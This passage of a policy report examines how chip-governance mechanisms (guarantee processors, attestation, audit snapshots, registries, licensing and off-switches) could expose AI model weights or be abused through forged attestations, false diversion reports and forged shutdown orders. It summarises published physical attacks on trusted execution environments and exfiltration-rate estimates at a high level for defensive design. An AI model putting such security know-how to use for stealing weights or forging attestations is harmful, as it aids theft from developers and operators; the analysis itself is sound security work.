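A plug-in guarantee processor could also weaken the protection of GPU memory. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, which relies on trusted execution environments, blocks other devices from reading that memory directly. Petrie and Aarne point out that NVIDIA might have to relax this rule for the guarantee processor. Unless the exception applied only to the genuine device, a malicious card in the next slot could read the memory too.

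Components other than the guarantee processor could also read the weights. NVIDIA's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small processor cores, and some of them run a system that already has full access to the GPU's memory. Someone who could install malicious firmware on those cores might be able to read the weights without a guarantee processor.

### Snapshots and logs for auditors

A snapshot is a copy of a chip's memory at one moment. Auditors could use a series of snapshots to check how a developer trained a model, but each would contain the model's weights at that point in training. If a verification scheme saved a one-terabyte snapshot every day of a 90-day training run, the archive would hold 90 terabytes, but a thief would need only the last snapshot, which would be nearly as good as the finished model.

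Developers already save their models' weights regularly, so a snapshot kept on their premises adds little risk. The risk grows when a regulator or auditor stores copies elsewhere, because a thief can then target whichever organisation is less secure.

To avoid this, the verifier could keep only a 32-byte fingerprint of each snapshot. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from a fingerprint, but an auditor can use it to check that the developer has not altered the snapshot since. The auditor could examine a few randomly chosen snapshots each week on the developer's premises, and the developer could delete the rest. About seven full snapshots would then exist at a time instead of 90.

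Detailed logs can also reveal secrets. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are working on hardware-signed records of training. In the approach Petrie and Aarne describe, an auditor can confirm the record after receiving logs that contain all the software and data the developer used. Someone who stole those logs would not have the model's weights but would know how to train a similar model.

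### Decryption keys and forged attestations

A developer that rents GPUs can store its weights encrypted and release the decryption key only to a machine that passes attestation. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that the company's attestation service checks evidence from both the GPU and the server's main processor before the developer sends the key. A thief who forged an attestation could therefore obtain the key and, with a copy of the encrypted file, read the weights.

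The GPU's protection depends on the main processor. The developer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, a section of the server that the operator is not supposed to be able to read. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's design, this virtual machine has all the privileges needed to configure the GPU.

Since 2025, researchers have shown that someone with physical access to a server can cheaply defeat the protections on its main processor. In each attack below, they fitted a small device between the processor and its memory. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory.

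| Attack | Published | Memory | What the attacker can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 2025 | DDR4 | Secrets from protected memory |
| WireTap | September 2025 | DDR4 | An Intel key for forging attestations |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | An Intel key for forging attestations; signing keys from a protected AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | The contents of another customer's protected Intel virtual machine; a valid attestation for a backdoored one |

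Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that the equipment for their attack cost less than $1,000, although earlier research had put such a setup at around $170,000. The WireTap attack was similarly cheap and took under 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual. The essay estimates that TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes, while Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, puts it at three. Schneier adds that the attacker must have compromised the server's operating system.

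DDRop is even cheaper, and harder to notice. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists $159 of parts per device when built in a batch of ten, excluding labour and research costs. An attacker who already controls the server's software needs one brief visit to install the device and can do everything else remotely. The researchers have published the complete design.

TEE.fail affected NVIDIA's GPU attestation. Chuang and colleagues forged the Intel part of the evidence and presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as if it came from theirs. They then ran two applications without any protection, including a chat interface for a language model, and still passed the attestation check. A developer relying on that check would have sent its key to a machine whose operator could read everything. The applications used Dstack, a software kit from Phala Network, so other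 systems for releasing keys may not have the same flaw.

DDRop's demonstrations targeted Intel and AMD processors. NVIDIA's protection depends on those processors, so a forged Intel attestation might also deceive a developer who uses NVIDIA GPUs, but this is an inference and has not been demonstrated in that work.

Intel does not promise to prevent physical attacks like TEE.fail, and it wrote in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research had not changed this position. The Ritual engineer's essay reports that AMD takes the same position and has no plans for a firmware update. Both companies also said that DDRop fell outside their threat models, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

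This position is reasonable for a processor sold to cloud companies that guard their own buildings, but it is a serious limitation for governance, because a regulator would use attestation when it did not trust whoever had the machine. Chuang and colleagues also report that Intel cannot fix the flaws in its current processors' memory encryption with an update.

### Who could get physical access?

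A thief might not need to go near the victim's data centre. If a service releases keys to any machine with a valid attestation, the thief can buy a genuine server, attack it at home and request the key. Flashbots, which develops software for the Ethereum blockchain, points out that a valid attestation doesn't show where the processor is. A criminal or a commercial rival could afford this.

If the service releases keys only to particular machines, the attacker has to get physical access to one of them. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that technicians, system administrators, contractors and people who tamper with servers during delivery could do this. A technician who didn't control the software would need an accomplice who did. A cloud company that also develops AI models would have physical access, control of the software and a motive to copy a customer's weights.

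Large cloud companies make such visits difficult. The Ritual engineer's essay describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres, and argues that several people would probably have to know about an attack there. Smaller data centres may have weaker security. An activist or extortionist working remotely would have to recruit someone on site.

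A thief would have physical access to the stolen server but not immediate access to the model weights. The server could no longer receive decryption keys once its owner noticed the theft and removed it from the approved list.

### Proving who runs the machine

Chip designers could prevent these attacks by changing how processors encrypt memory, but Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, argues that waiting for robust hardware fixes is not realistic as of 2026. Sakurai instead proposes that the organisation running a server should vouch for it:

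1. The organisation reads the processor's unique identifier from evidence that the manufacturer has signed.
2. It issues its own certificate for that identifier.
3. Before sending a key, the developer carries out the usual attestation and checks that the identifier in it matches the certificate.

A thief who used a stolen attestation key to forge an attestation on their own server would still fail the last step, because the key is tied to the identifier of the machine it came from. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel processors in Sakurai's tests. If someone steals a server, the organisation can revoke its certificate without waiting for the manufacturer.

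Intel has a similar system called Platform Ownership Endorsements, which Sakurai says the company now ships with its attestation software. Intel designed it for its own processors, while Sakurai's prototype also supports AMD's and Arm's.

Neither system would stop a dishonest technician. Sakurai assumes that the attacker cannot physically reach the organisation's machines, and a technician's server would have a genuine certificate. If a company published all its certificates, a rival could also use them to count its servers. The company could avoid this by sending each certificate only to the customers who use that server.

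A developer can also verify one machine and then be tricked into sending its secrets to another. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. The researchers tested seven ways of combining the two, and none prevented an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine. Sakurai argues that certificates from the server's owner could help here too.

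### The secure enclosure

A secure enclosure that reacted to tampering quickly enough would protect a machine even from people who work beside it. The tamper-evident enclosures that Petrie and Aarne describe would do little to prevent the theft of model weights, because the thief would already have a copy by the time an inspector noticed the damage.

A tamper-responsive enclosure has a mesh of fine conductors in its walls. Sensors continuously measure the mesh's electrical properties, and other sensors can detect lasers, radiation or sudden changes in temperature. If a reading changes, the device erases its keys and data. A battery keeps the sensors running when the power is off.

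Designers could also derive the device's secret key from tiny physical irregularities in the enclosure. Cutting the enclosure would change the key and make the encrypted data unreadable. This method needs no battery, but deriving the key might take seconds, while active sensors can respond within milliseconds. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest that designers may need both.

Erasing keys is enough to protect weights. Permanently disabling the chip is meant to stop an owner from using it after removing the controls. After a false alarm, honest owners could reload erased keys and weights, but they would have to replace a disabled chip.

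An enclosure around the GPU alone would leave out the memory of the server's main processor, which was the target of all the attacks on trusted execution environments. If a developer released keys based on the main processor's attestation, a thief could attack that memory without breaching the enclosure. An enclosure around the whole server would cover both the GPU and the memory.

Petrie and Aarne explain that larger enclosures are easier to fit to existing equipment, but a thief who opens one reaches every GPU inside. Engineers would prefer never to open an enclosure, but the more chips it contains, the sooner one will fail. Designers could include spare chips and leave the broken ones in place.

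Cooling also limits the design. An NVIDIA B200 can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure's wall without giving an attacker a way in.

It is unclear how well such an enclosure would withstand a state. Petrie and Aarne, writing in April 2025, think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they could not estimate the cost per device. At the time, four devices on sale had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, though researchers had broken an older IBM model.

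### Encryption between chips

Encrypting the connections between chips would stop a thief from copying weights off a cable or a switch. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, each guarantee processor generates a temporary key and sends it to approved chips, encrypted so that only they can read it. The processor then uses that key to encrypt everything its chip sends.

The amount of processing needed for encryption would depend on how much traffic designers wanted to protect. Petrie and Aarne assume about 75 operations to encrypt and authenticate each byte. The fast links between H100s carry up to 900 billion bytes a second, so encrypting them would take 6.75×10¹³ operations a second, or about 3% of the chip's capacity. Encrypting all traffic to the chip's memory would take about 11%, and encrypting the slower connection to the rest of the server would take only 0.5%. Dedicated circuits might encrypt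 the traffic more efficiently.

This scheme could leak secrets in two ways. Each chip uses the same key for all its recipients, so a thief who compromised one recipient could read everything the chip sent to the whole group. The guarantee processors also need a list of which public key belongs to which chip. If one organisation supplied that list, an intruder there could add a spy's device as an approved recipient. Petrie and Aarne suggest that several parties monitor manufacturing and publish their own lists, so outsiders can check them for differences.

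### Open and auditable designs

Encryption between chips does not protect weights from the guarantee processor, which holds the keys. The owner has to trust that the processor contains no backdoor. Petrie and Aarne suggest that inspectors compare FlexHEG's open-source design with physical scans of randomly chosen chips.

The number of scans needed depends on how many chips the attacker altered. If a factory put a backdoor in 1% of the chips, and scans always detected it, inspectors who scanned 100 chips would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. Scanning 300 would raise the chance to 95%. A backdoor in only a few chips meant for one customer would be much harder to find this way.

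Petrie and Aarne also suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and accepting the majority result. This would protect well against false results, but it would make leaks more likely. Suppose each processor independently has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor. The chance that at least two do, which is enough to control the majority, is about 0.03%. But if all three can read the weights, a single backdoored processor is enough to leak them, and the chance that there is at least one is about 3%.

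The Ritual engineer's essay describes the same conflict in networks of trusted execution environments, where adding operators makes results more reliable but puts secrets at greater risk. A designer could reduce the problem by letting only one processor read the weights and giving the others less sensitive measurements to check.

### Reports without weights and a narrow way out

A guarantee processor only has to send out a signed certificate that the job complied, not the data it reads. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says that hardware could even let outside auditors run sophisticated tests on a model without direct access to its weights.

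Certificates would not contain weights if the processor worked as intended. If an attacker took over the processor, the owner would need a way to stop it from sending the weights, such as making the reporting channel very slow. The table shows how long various secrets would take to leak at two speeds. The sizes of the code and the training notes are illustrative.

| Secret | Size | At 1 kilobyte a second | At 10 megabytes a second |
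|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 32 years | 28 hours |
| Training code | 10 megabytes | 2.8 hours | 1 second |
| Notes on a training method | 100 kilobytes | 100 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| Decryption key | 32 bytes | 0.03 seconds | 3 microseconds |

At 1 kilobyte a second, the weights would be obsolete long before a thief had copied them all. Even a compressed copy a quarter of the size would take eight years. At 10 megabytes a second, a thief could steal the full model over a weekend.

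The limit has to apply to the whole data centre. If 10,000 chips could each send 1 kilobyte a second, together they could send 10 megabytes a second, and a thief who controlled them all could copy a one-terabyte model in about 28 hours. If each chip instead sent one 1-kilobyte report a day, the total would be 10 megabytes a day, and copying the model would take about 274 years.

The owner should also enforce the limit with separate equipment, because an attacker who controlled the guarantee processor could ignore a limit set there. The regulator would lose little by allowing this, since it would notice if an owner blocked the reports entirely. Every other route out of the data centre would also need a limit, or the attacker would use one of those instead.

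A slow channel therefore protects large secrets, such as weights, memory snapshots and big collections of training data, but not small ones, such as decryption keys, training methods or individual prompts. A 32-byte key would fit inside a single report, and a thief who had already copied the encrypted weights could use it to read them. Similarly, Flashbots says an attacker may be able to forge attestations after learning only a few secret bits.

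Small secrets need other protection. The developer could keep decryption keys in a part of the system that the guarantee processor cannot read, and fix the format of reports so they have no room for extra data. Replacing keys regularly would also help, but only for files the thief had not yet copied.

### Registries and location records

A thief who wants the chips themselves would be more interested in a chip registry. IAPS suggests such a registry might list each chip's serial number, its buyer and the place or country where the buyer installed it. A gang could use the list to choose a lightly guarded site, and a saboteur could look for buildings with a large share of a company's computing power.

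Delay-based location records are less useful to a thief. IAPS estimates their precision at about 10 to 1,000 kilometres. But coarse data can still identify a building when combined with other information. For example, an area with a radius of 10 kilometres may contain only one large data centre.

Records of how owners use their chips could help a commercial rival. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence keeps a year of power and utilisation data by default, and someone who stole it might learn when a developer started its large training runs and how long they took.

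Keeping the data for less time would limit that damage. If NVIDIA kept it for 30 days, an intruder who broke in once would get about 8% as much history. But the latest record would still show where the chips are now, which is what a thief needs.

A regulator could store less data. To enforce export controls, it may need to know only whether a chip is outside the restricted countries, so it could record a signed yes or no and delete the measurements. It could also keep owners' names in a separate database with different administrators, so that one stolen password would not reveal both who owns a chip and where it is.

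Deleting location data makes it harder for victims of theft to find their chips. IAPS lists finding stolen chips among the benefits of location verification, and compares it to the registers that mobile networks use to reject stolen phones. The owner could avoid much of this problem by keeping the chip's exact address and giving it to the police after a theft. The regulator would still need a way to contact the stolen chip and measure its new location.

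### How the same hardware can protect weights

Without special protection, model weights are fairly exposed to anyone who controls the machine. *CloakLM* (2026), a study of model theft, describes ordinary systems in which weights travel unencrypted between the server and the GPU, then stay in the GPU's memory while the service runs. Encryption and attestation, which governance schemes also rely on, make the weights harder to copy.

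NVIDIA has improved this protection with each generation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that the H100's protected mode encrypted data travelling between the server and the GPU, but not the GPU's memory or the fast links between GPUs. The newer Blackwell chips protect weights in all three places, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). NVIDIA supports this across up to eight GPUs in its HGX B200 and B300 systems. In the company's own tests with one large language model, the protected mode reduced output by 1% to 7.5%.

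Governance could add to this protection. O'Gara and colleagues note that encrypted links meant to verify or limit the size of a cluster could also prevent unauthorised access to weights and training data. A tamper-responsive enclosure would help against the physical attacks that Intel and AMD exclude. But developers can already turn on NVIDIA's protected mode without a governance scheme, so governance should be credited only with the protection it adds.

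The balance of benefit and risk would differ between developers. A developer that rents GPUs from a company it does not fully trust could gain a great deal from an enclosure that the company's technicians cannot open. The gain would be smaller for a developer that trains models in its own well-guarded building, and it would have to accept a new component that might be able to read its models' weights.

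## Can a rival or an impostor misuse the rules without hacking anything?

A rival could stop a competitor's chips without breaking into anything by persuading the authoriser that the competitor had broken the rules. The authoriser would stop renewing the licences, and the owner would have to disprove the accusation before its chips ran out of allowance. An impostor could attempt something similar with a forged order. A chipmaker could openly use a control it lawfully holds to win a commercial dispute.

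No licensing scheme for AI chips exists yet, so nobody has had the chance to misuse one. But the Chip Security Act could create an official channel for reporting suspected diversion (moving chips to a country or user that export rules forbid).

### Who would report, and on what evidence?

The duty to report has changed as the Act has moved through Congress. Eastland's sources said the Act changed little in the final negotiations over the defence bill, but Congress had not released the final text when they spoke. Two earlier versions from Congressman Huizenga of Michigan handle false reports quite differently. The first is a discussion draft, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025), and the second is a formal amendment, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026).

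| | Draft of August 2025 | Amendment of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Anyone licensed or otherwise authorised to export the chips | The Commerce Department would decide |
| Compulsory? | Yes | Only if the department's final rule includes the duty |
| What triggers a report | "Credible information" that a chip is in the wrong place, has gone to the wrong user or has suffered tampering | A check fails to confirm that a chip has not been illegally diverted, including cases with evidence of tampering |
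| Time allowed | "Promptly" | Takes account of a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism |
| Owner's right to answer | None stated | None stated |

The Standard's news summary of the Act, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, describes the duty as falling on chipmakers that suspect diversion.

The 2025 draft does not define "credible information". A rival could send an exporter photographs, serial numbers and a statement from a supposed witness, and the exporter would have to decide whether they were credible. It would usually be safest to pass them on, because the exporter could get into trouble for not reporting them. Neither version adds a penalty for a false report.

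The 2026 amendment makes a bare accusation less useful because the trigger is a failed check. But it also allows a report without any sign of wrongdoing if there is no proof that the chip is where it should be.

Huizenga's amendment would also let the Commerce Department record each exported chip's location and current user, and demand information for that record from anyone involved in making, selling, guarding or distributing the chips. A distributor with a grudge could therefore name a false user, and the amendment gives the owner no right to see or correct the entry. The amendment relies on two sections of an older law, the Export Control Reform Act, for procedure. The department would have to consult the public before finalising its rules, so it could still add a right of reply.

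### How much does a failed check prove?

A chip can fail a location check for innocent reasons. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once and that some data centres deliberately have no internet connection. It concludes that a missing signal is not reliable evidence of diversion or tampering.

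Suppose 10 of 1,000 data centres have diverted chips. If 90% of the diverters and 5% of the honest owners fail a check, 9 diverters and about 50 honest owners will fail. Only about 15% of the failures would involve a real violation.

Outside tips could make the evidence much stronger. Suppose the authoriser receives tips about 5 of the 10 diverters, and rivals send false tips about 20 honest owners. If the tips and the checks are independent, about 4.5 diverters and 1 honest owner will have both a tip and a failed check. About 82% of the owners with both would be guilty.

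But a rival could wait to send its tip until the competitor's site was offline for maintenance, which cloud companies often announce to customers. If all 20 false tips coincided with failed checks, only about 18% of the owners with both a tip and a failed check would be guilty. The authoriser should repeat the check after the maintenance ends. If a site is permanently offline, the authoriser would have to send an inspector.

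### One false report, from complaint to shutdown

This example adds a future licensing scheme to the Chip Security Act, because the Act itself would not switch chips off. A cloud company in Malaysia has 10,000 chips. Each chip can hold seven days' allowance and renews it daily. A competitor claims that 2,000 of the chips are now in China.

| Day | What happens | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
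| 0 | The competitor sends the chipmaker an anonymous complaint with real serial numbers, during announced maintenance | A rule that complainants identify themselves and sign a statement |
| 1 | The location check fails, and the chipmaker reports the company | A call to the company and a second check after the maintenance |
| 2 | An official at the authoriser accepts the report | An inspection, or a review by someone who did not handle the complaint |
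| 3 | The official removes all 10,000 chips from the approved list, and renewals stop | Notice and a hearing; a second official's approval; a limit to the 2,000 chips in the complaint |
| 9 to 10 | The allowances run out and the chips stop | An urgent appeal that restarts renewals |
| 12 | An inspector finds all the chips in Malaysia, and the authoriser restores the licences | Too late to prevent the loss |

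The false report is easiest to stop on day 1. An honest owner with a working internet connection can answer the accusation within hours by having the chips reply to a nearby landmark server. Fast replies would show that the chips are not in China, unless someone had copied their keys.

The owner can do this only if it knows about the accusation. In the example, the owner might first notice on day 3, when renewals fail, and would then have at least six days before the chips stopped. If the chips could hold only one day's allowance, the owner would have almost no time. The authoriser should therefore alert the owner to every refusal, with the reason and a way to appeal.

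Investigators might not have time to check every report carefully. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that an earlier version of the Act would create work for ten extra full-time staff, at an average of $240,000 each a year. The staff would write regulations, process licence applications, find unlicensed exporters and prepare reports for Congress, but the estimate does not mention investigating complaints. If five of them worked only on such reports, for 1,800 hours a year each, and spent 30 hours on each report, they could handle 300 a year. Monthly checks of the 1,000 data centres above would produce about 700 failures a year.

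A rival's false complaint might hurt a company even if its chips kept running. Customers could leave once they heard about an investigation, and they might not return after the company was cleared. Keeping complaints confidential until someone had checked them would reduce this harm.

### Forged orders

An impostor could send the authoriser an order in a minister's name to disable a chip, or pose as the chip's owner and report it stolen. The authoriser's staff would then disable the chip using their normal access.

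A bill now before Congress would create another kind of order that someone could forge. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down an AI system that could cause catastrophic harm. The bill covers AI models, not chips, but a developer, like an authoriser, would have to decide quickly whether an alarming order was genuine.

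Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the developer would have to carry out an order as soon as practicable. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day. The bill would apply only to developers that earn at least $500 million a year from the system.

The size of the fine could help an impostor. A developer at the $500 million threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its model. If it ignores an order that has probability *p* of being genuine, its expected fine is *p* × $20 million a day. If it obeys, its expected loss of revenue to a fake order is (1 − *p*) × $1.4 million a day. On these figures, obeying is cheaper whenever *p* is above about 6.4%, so the developer would do better to obey even an order it thought was 93% likely to be fake.

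This calculation uses the maximum fine and leaves out the cost of losing customers. It also assumes that the developer can't check the order first. The law could remove much of the pressure by giving developers a short, fixed time to confirm that an order is real, with no penalty for taking that time.

Some features of the bill would make a forgery harder to sustain. Anadolu notes that the department would have no direct access to the developer's servers, so an employee of the developer would see the order before anything stopped. The developer would also have to confirm that it had complied. If it sent the confirmation to an address it already had on file, the department would quickly discover the forgery, but if it used an address in the forged order, the confirmation would go to the impostor.

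The same precautions would work for chips:

- **Signed orders.** The authority would sign each order with a key that the authoriser had verified in advance.
- **A call back.** Staff would confirm the order by using contact details already on file.
- **A register of orders.** The authority would give each order a number that the recipient could look up.
- **No secrecy about checking.** An order could be confidential, but it could never forbid the recipient from confirming it with the authority.

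A signature would not stop an impostor who had taken over an official's account and could use the signing system. The Austin car dealership had this problem when someone sent commands with a former colleague's password. Requiring a second signature from another agency would make such an attack harder. The Kill Switch bill already requires Homeland Security to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, so either could provide that signature. But a second agency could also delay a genuine order.

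If the law prescribes one set of checks, an impostor could study them and prepare to pass them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, argues in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that government standards can create "a sort of false baseline of safety", where companies meet the standards and then stop improving. Thierer was discussing AI safety in general, but the argument also applies to forged orders. The law could instead set a minimum and let recipients add more checks.

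### Locks in commercial disputes

A chipmaker that controlled part of the licensing system could use that control against its customers. In Petrie's 2024 design, the regulator approves licences and the chipmaker distributes them. In a dispute over an unpaid bill, the chipmaker could stop delivering a customer's licences and blame a technical problem. It could also threaten to withhold licences if the customer bought a competitor's chips.

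NVIDIA already combines commercial and compliance roles, since it requires some foreign customers to run Fleet Intelligence. There is no public evidence that NVIDIA has used the software against a customer, but the company has a financial interest in how the authorities treat its customers. According to a New York Times report relayed by Infobae, the Commerce Department's investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys from NVIDIA, moved to the Justice Department after a senior NVIDIA executive contacted Commerce officials. The report does not establish that the contact was improper or caused the move, and Megaspeed says it complies with export law. An authoriser could publish a record of such contacts to make them easier to judge.

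A lock can affect a sale even if nobody ever uses it. CSIS reports that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter jet, partly because they were concerned that the US could control it through its software. Cost and a wish for independence also influenced them, so it is unclear how much the software mattered. The comparison with AI chips is also inexact, because these countries were worried about a government, whereas a cloud company would have to trust both a government and its supplier.

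A law could forbid chipmakers from using governance functions for any commercial purpose. The ban would have to cover failures to act, such as withholding or delaying a licence, as well as commands. The chipmaker could still sue a customer for an unpaid bill. To make the ban enforceable, the system should record who stopped a licence, when and on whose order. The customer should be able to obtain that record and claim damages.

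Such a ban would be hardest to enforce when the chipmaker had a plausible excuse for stopping a customer's licences, such as suspected tampering. If only the authoriser could order a refusal, the chipmaker could report its suspicion but would have to keep delivering licences until the authoriser decided, which would also give a real violator more time.

### How delay helps a real violator

Taking longer to check a report gives an honest owner more protection, but it also gives a guilty owner more time to use the chips. The table shows how much computation 10,000 chips could perform before the last one stopped, at the H100 training speed assumed earlier. Each row includes the seven-day allowance the chips still hold when renewals stop.

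| Notice before renewals stop | Operations performed | Share of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4×10²⁴ | 24% |
| 3 days | 3.5×10²⁴ | 35% |
| 14 days | 7.3×10²⁴ | 73% |
| 30 days | 1.3×10²⁵ | 128% |

Anderson and Fuloria suggested giving households with smart meters 14 days' warning. With AI chips, the same warning could give a violator time to finish most of a large training run, or a smuggler time to hide chips or invent records.

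The authoriser could reduce this benefit without stopping the chips. While it investigated, it could let the chips' allowances fall to one day and then renew them a day at a time. After a 14-day notice, a violator would have one day left instead of seven, and its total would fall from 73% to 52% of the threshold. An honest owner's chips would keep working, but they would stop if the authoriser failed for more than a day.

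The authoriser could also inspect the site before telling the owner about the complaint, so a guilty owner would have less time to hide evidence. This would work well for an accusation that chips are missing, since an inspector can count them, but would not help much with one about what the chips were computing.

In a real emergency, the authoriser might have to act first and hold the hearing afterwards, as in the Kill Switch bill. According to Anadolu, a developer could ask the Secretary to reconsider an order within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force, and the developer could later go to a federal appeals court. A chip owner who had to wait 48 hours for a decision would lose $1.44 million of computing on the 10,000 chips, at $3 an hour each. That may be acceptable if the authoriser has strong evidence of imminent harm, but it would be a poor rule for a competitor's unverified complaint.

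### Making false reports expensive

Penalties would deter a rival from filing false reports only if the expected penalty exceeded the expected gain. Suppose a successful false report is worth $2 million to the rival and one in five succeeds, so each report is worth $400,000 on average. If investigators can prove the lie in 10% of cases, the penalty has to exceed $4 million. If complainants have to identify themselves and the chance of proof rises to 50%, the penalty only has to exceed $800,000.

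The penalty should apply only to people who knowingly lie. Otherwise, an employee who saw suspicious crates might stay silent for fear of being wrong, which would help real smugglers. The authoriser could also protect whistleblowers from retaliation by keeping the complainant's name from the accused owner. Penalties would have less effect on a rival in a country that refused to cooperate, so the authoriser would need to treat complaints from there more cautiously.

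Compensation would help honest owners even when nobody could identify the liar. Suppose the scheme covers 1,000 data centres with 10,000 chips each, every chip rents for $3 an hour, and the authoriser wrongly stops five data centres for three days each year. The lost computing would be worth $10.8 million a year, or $1.08 for each chip in the scheme. A chip can earn about $26,000 a year at that rate, so a small annual fee per chip could pay for the fund.

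Full compensation could create a new kind of fraud. An owner with idle chips might arrange a false report against itself and collect more than it could have earned by renting them out. The fund could prevent this by paying only for work that the shutdown interrupted, which the owner could prove with contracts and usage records. It might also pay part of the claim within days, because a small cloud company could go bankrupt while waiting for a court to decide the rest.

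## Do governance functions make AI chips less secure than they already are?

Off-switches would make AI chips less secure in at least one way, because they would give someone outside the company that owns the chips a new power to stop them. Simple location checks would add much less risk. The two sides of the public debate often blur this difference, since NVIDIA mostly attacks off-switches while supporters of the Chip Security Act mostly defend location checks.

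### NVIDIA's objection

NVIDIA's August 2025 blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls hard-wired kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It argues that a control that could disable GPUs remotely would be a single point of failure, whereas secure systems have several layers of protection so that no one flaw can bring them down. It adds that the law requires companies to fix vulnerabilities, as they did with the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, and not to create them.

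The post compares a kill switch to a remote control that a dealer keeps for a car's parking brake. The dealership in Austin had a similar system.

NVIDIA also lists machines that rely on its GPUs, including CT scanners, game consoles and air-traffic radar. Many of these would fall outside the Chip Security Act, because Huizenga's amendment of June 2026 covers only chips designed or marketed for data centres. A hospital could still lose a service it rents from a data centre.

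If NVIDIA's argument applied to every central control, it would also rule out the company's own signed firmware. But signed firmware protects owners by keeping criminals from installing their own firmware, and an owner can often test an update on a few machines first. An operating licence gives the owner little benefit beyond making stolen chips less useful, and an owner who distrusts the authoriser can't refuse it.

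NVIDIA objects to secret controls and to centralised ones. An authoriser could answer the first objection by publishing its design and telling customers about it before they buy, but the second would remain because attackers could still target the authoriser.

Some researchers who want governments to regulate computing power share this concern. Sastry, Heim and colleagues, for example, would use remote enforcement sparingly, if at all.

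In 2025, the Chinese regulator questioned NVIDIA about American backdoors. This supports NVIDIA's warning that built-in controls could damage trust in American technology, because a buyer can't easily prove that a chip has no hidden function. The questioning isn't evidence that a backdoor exists, and China has an obvious interest in opposing controls meant to keep chips away from it.

### The case for location checks

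The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, argues in *The Chip Security Act* that location checks would only report where a chip is. The software would time a signal to locate a chip to within about 50 miles. It could not slow the chip, switch it off or read its work, and the chip would keep running even if someone moved it. Chipmakers could add the checks through a software update because modern GPUs already have the necessary attestation features.

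The group also points out that companies already collect more revealing data, such as each GPU's power use. It compares the small added risk with an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* describes location verification as a key proposal for enforcing export controls against large-scale smuggling.

This is a good answer to the charge that location checks are kill switches, but a less complete one to concerns about hacking. Using existing hardware avoids new hardware flaws, but the new software could still contain mistakes, and someone has to run the landmark servers and store the results. An attacker who corrupted an update to the reporting software might reach every server that ran it.

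Designers could limit that danger by letting the software request a signed answer from the GPU but not change the GPU's settings. The server could also initiate the connection to the landmark, so it would not have to accept connections from the internet.

The two sides also disagree about consent. In its post, NVIDIA accepts "optional software features, controlled by the user". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes this passage in support of location checks but leaves out the word "optional". A legally required check would not be optional, even if the owner installed and ran the software.

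Enforcement can still work if owners can switch the software off. A smuggler could switch it off too, but the missing reports would prompt an inspection. An honest owner who suspected an attack could switch it off, explain why and keep working. Owners couldn't do this under a licensing scheme.

NVIDIA has since moved closer to the supporters' position by requiring neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. This weakens the argument that tracking must always be voluntary, but it does not contradict NVIDIA's case against kill switches.

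### Is tracking too untested?

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes NVIDIA, opposed the Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In the same article, Congressman Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, said NVIDIA representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements but never put this in writing. NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

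For security, the more serious criticism is that the technology is "untested". The prototypes on H100 chips show that a GPU can answer a location query, but they don't show that a worldwide system would withstand people trying to break it.

Trade associations want someone to validate the technology at global scale before the Act takes effect. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a trap because nobody can test a global system without deploying one. A gradual rollout would avoid the problem. Huizenga's amendment would let the Commerce Department require different mechanisms for different regions and companies, so the department could start with a few data centres and pay researchers to attack the system before expanding it.

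### The Clipper chip

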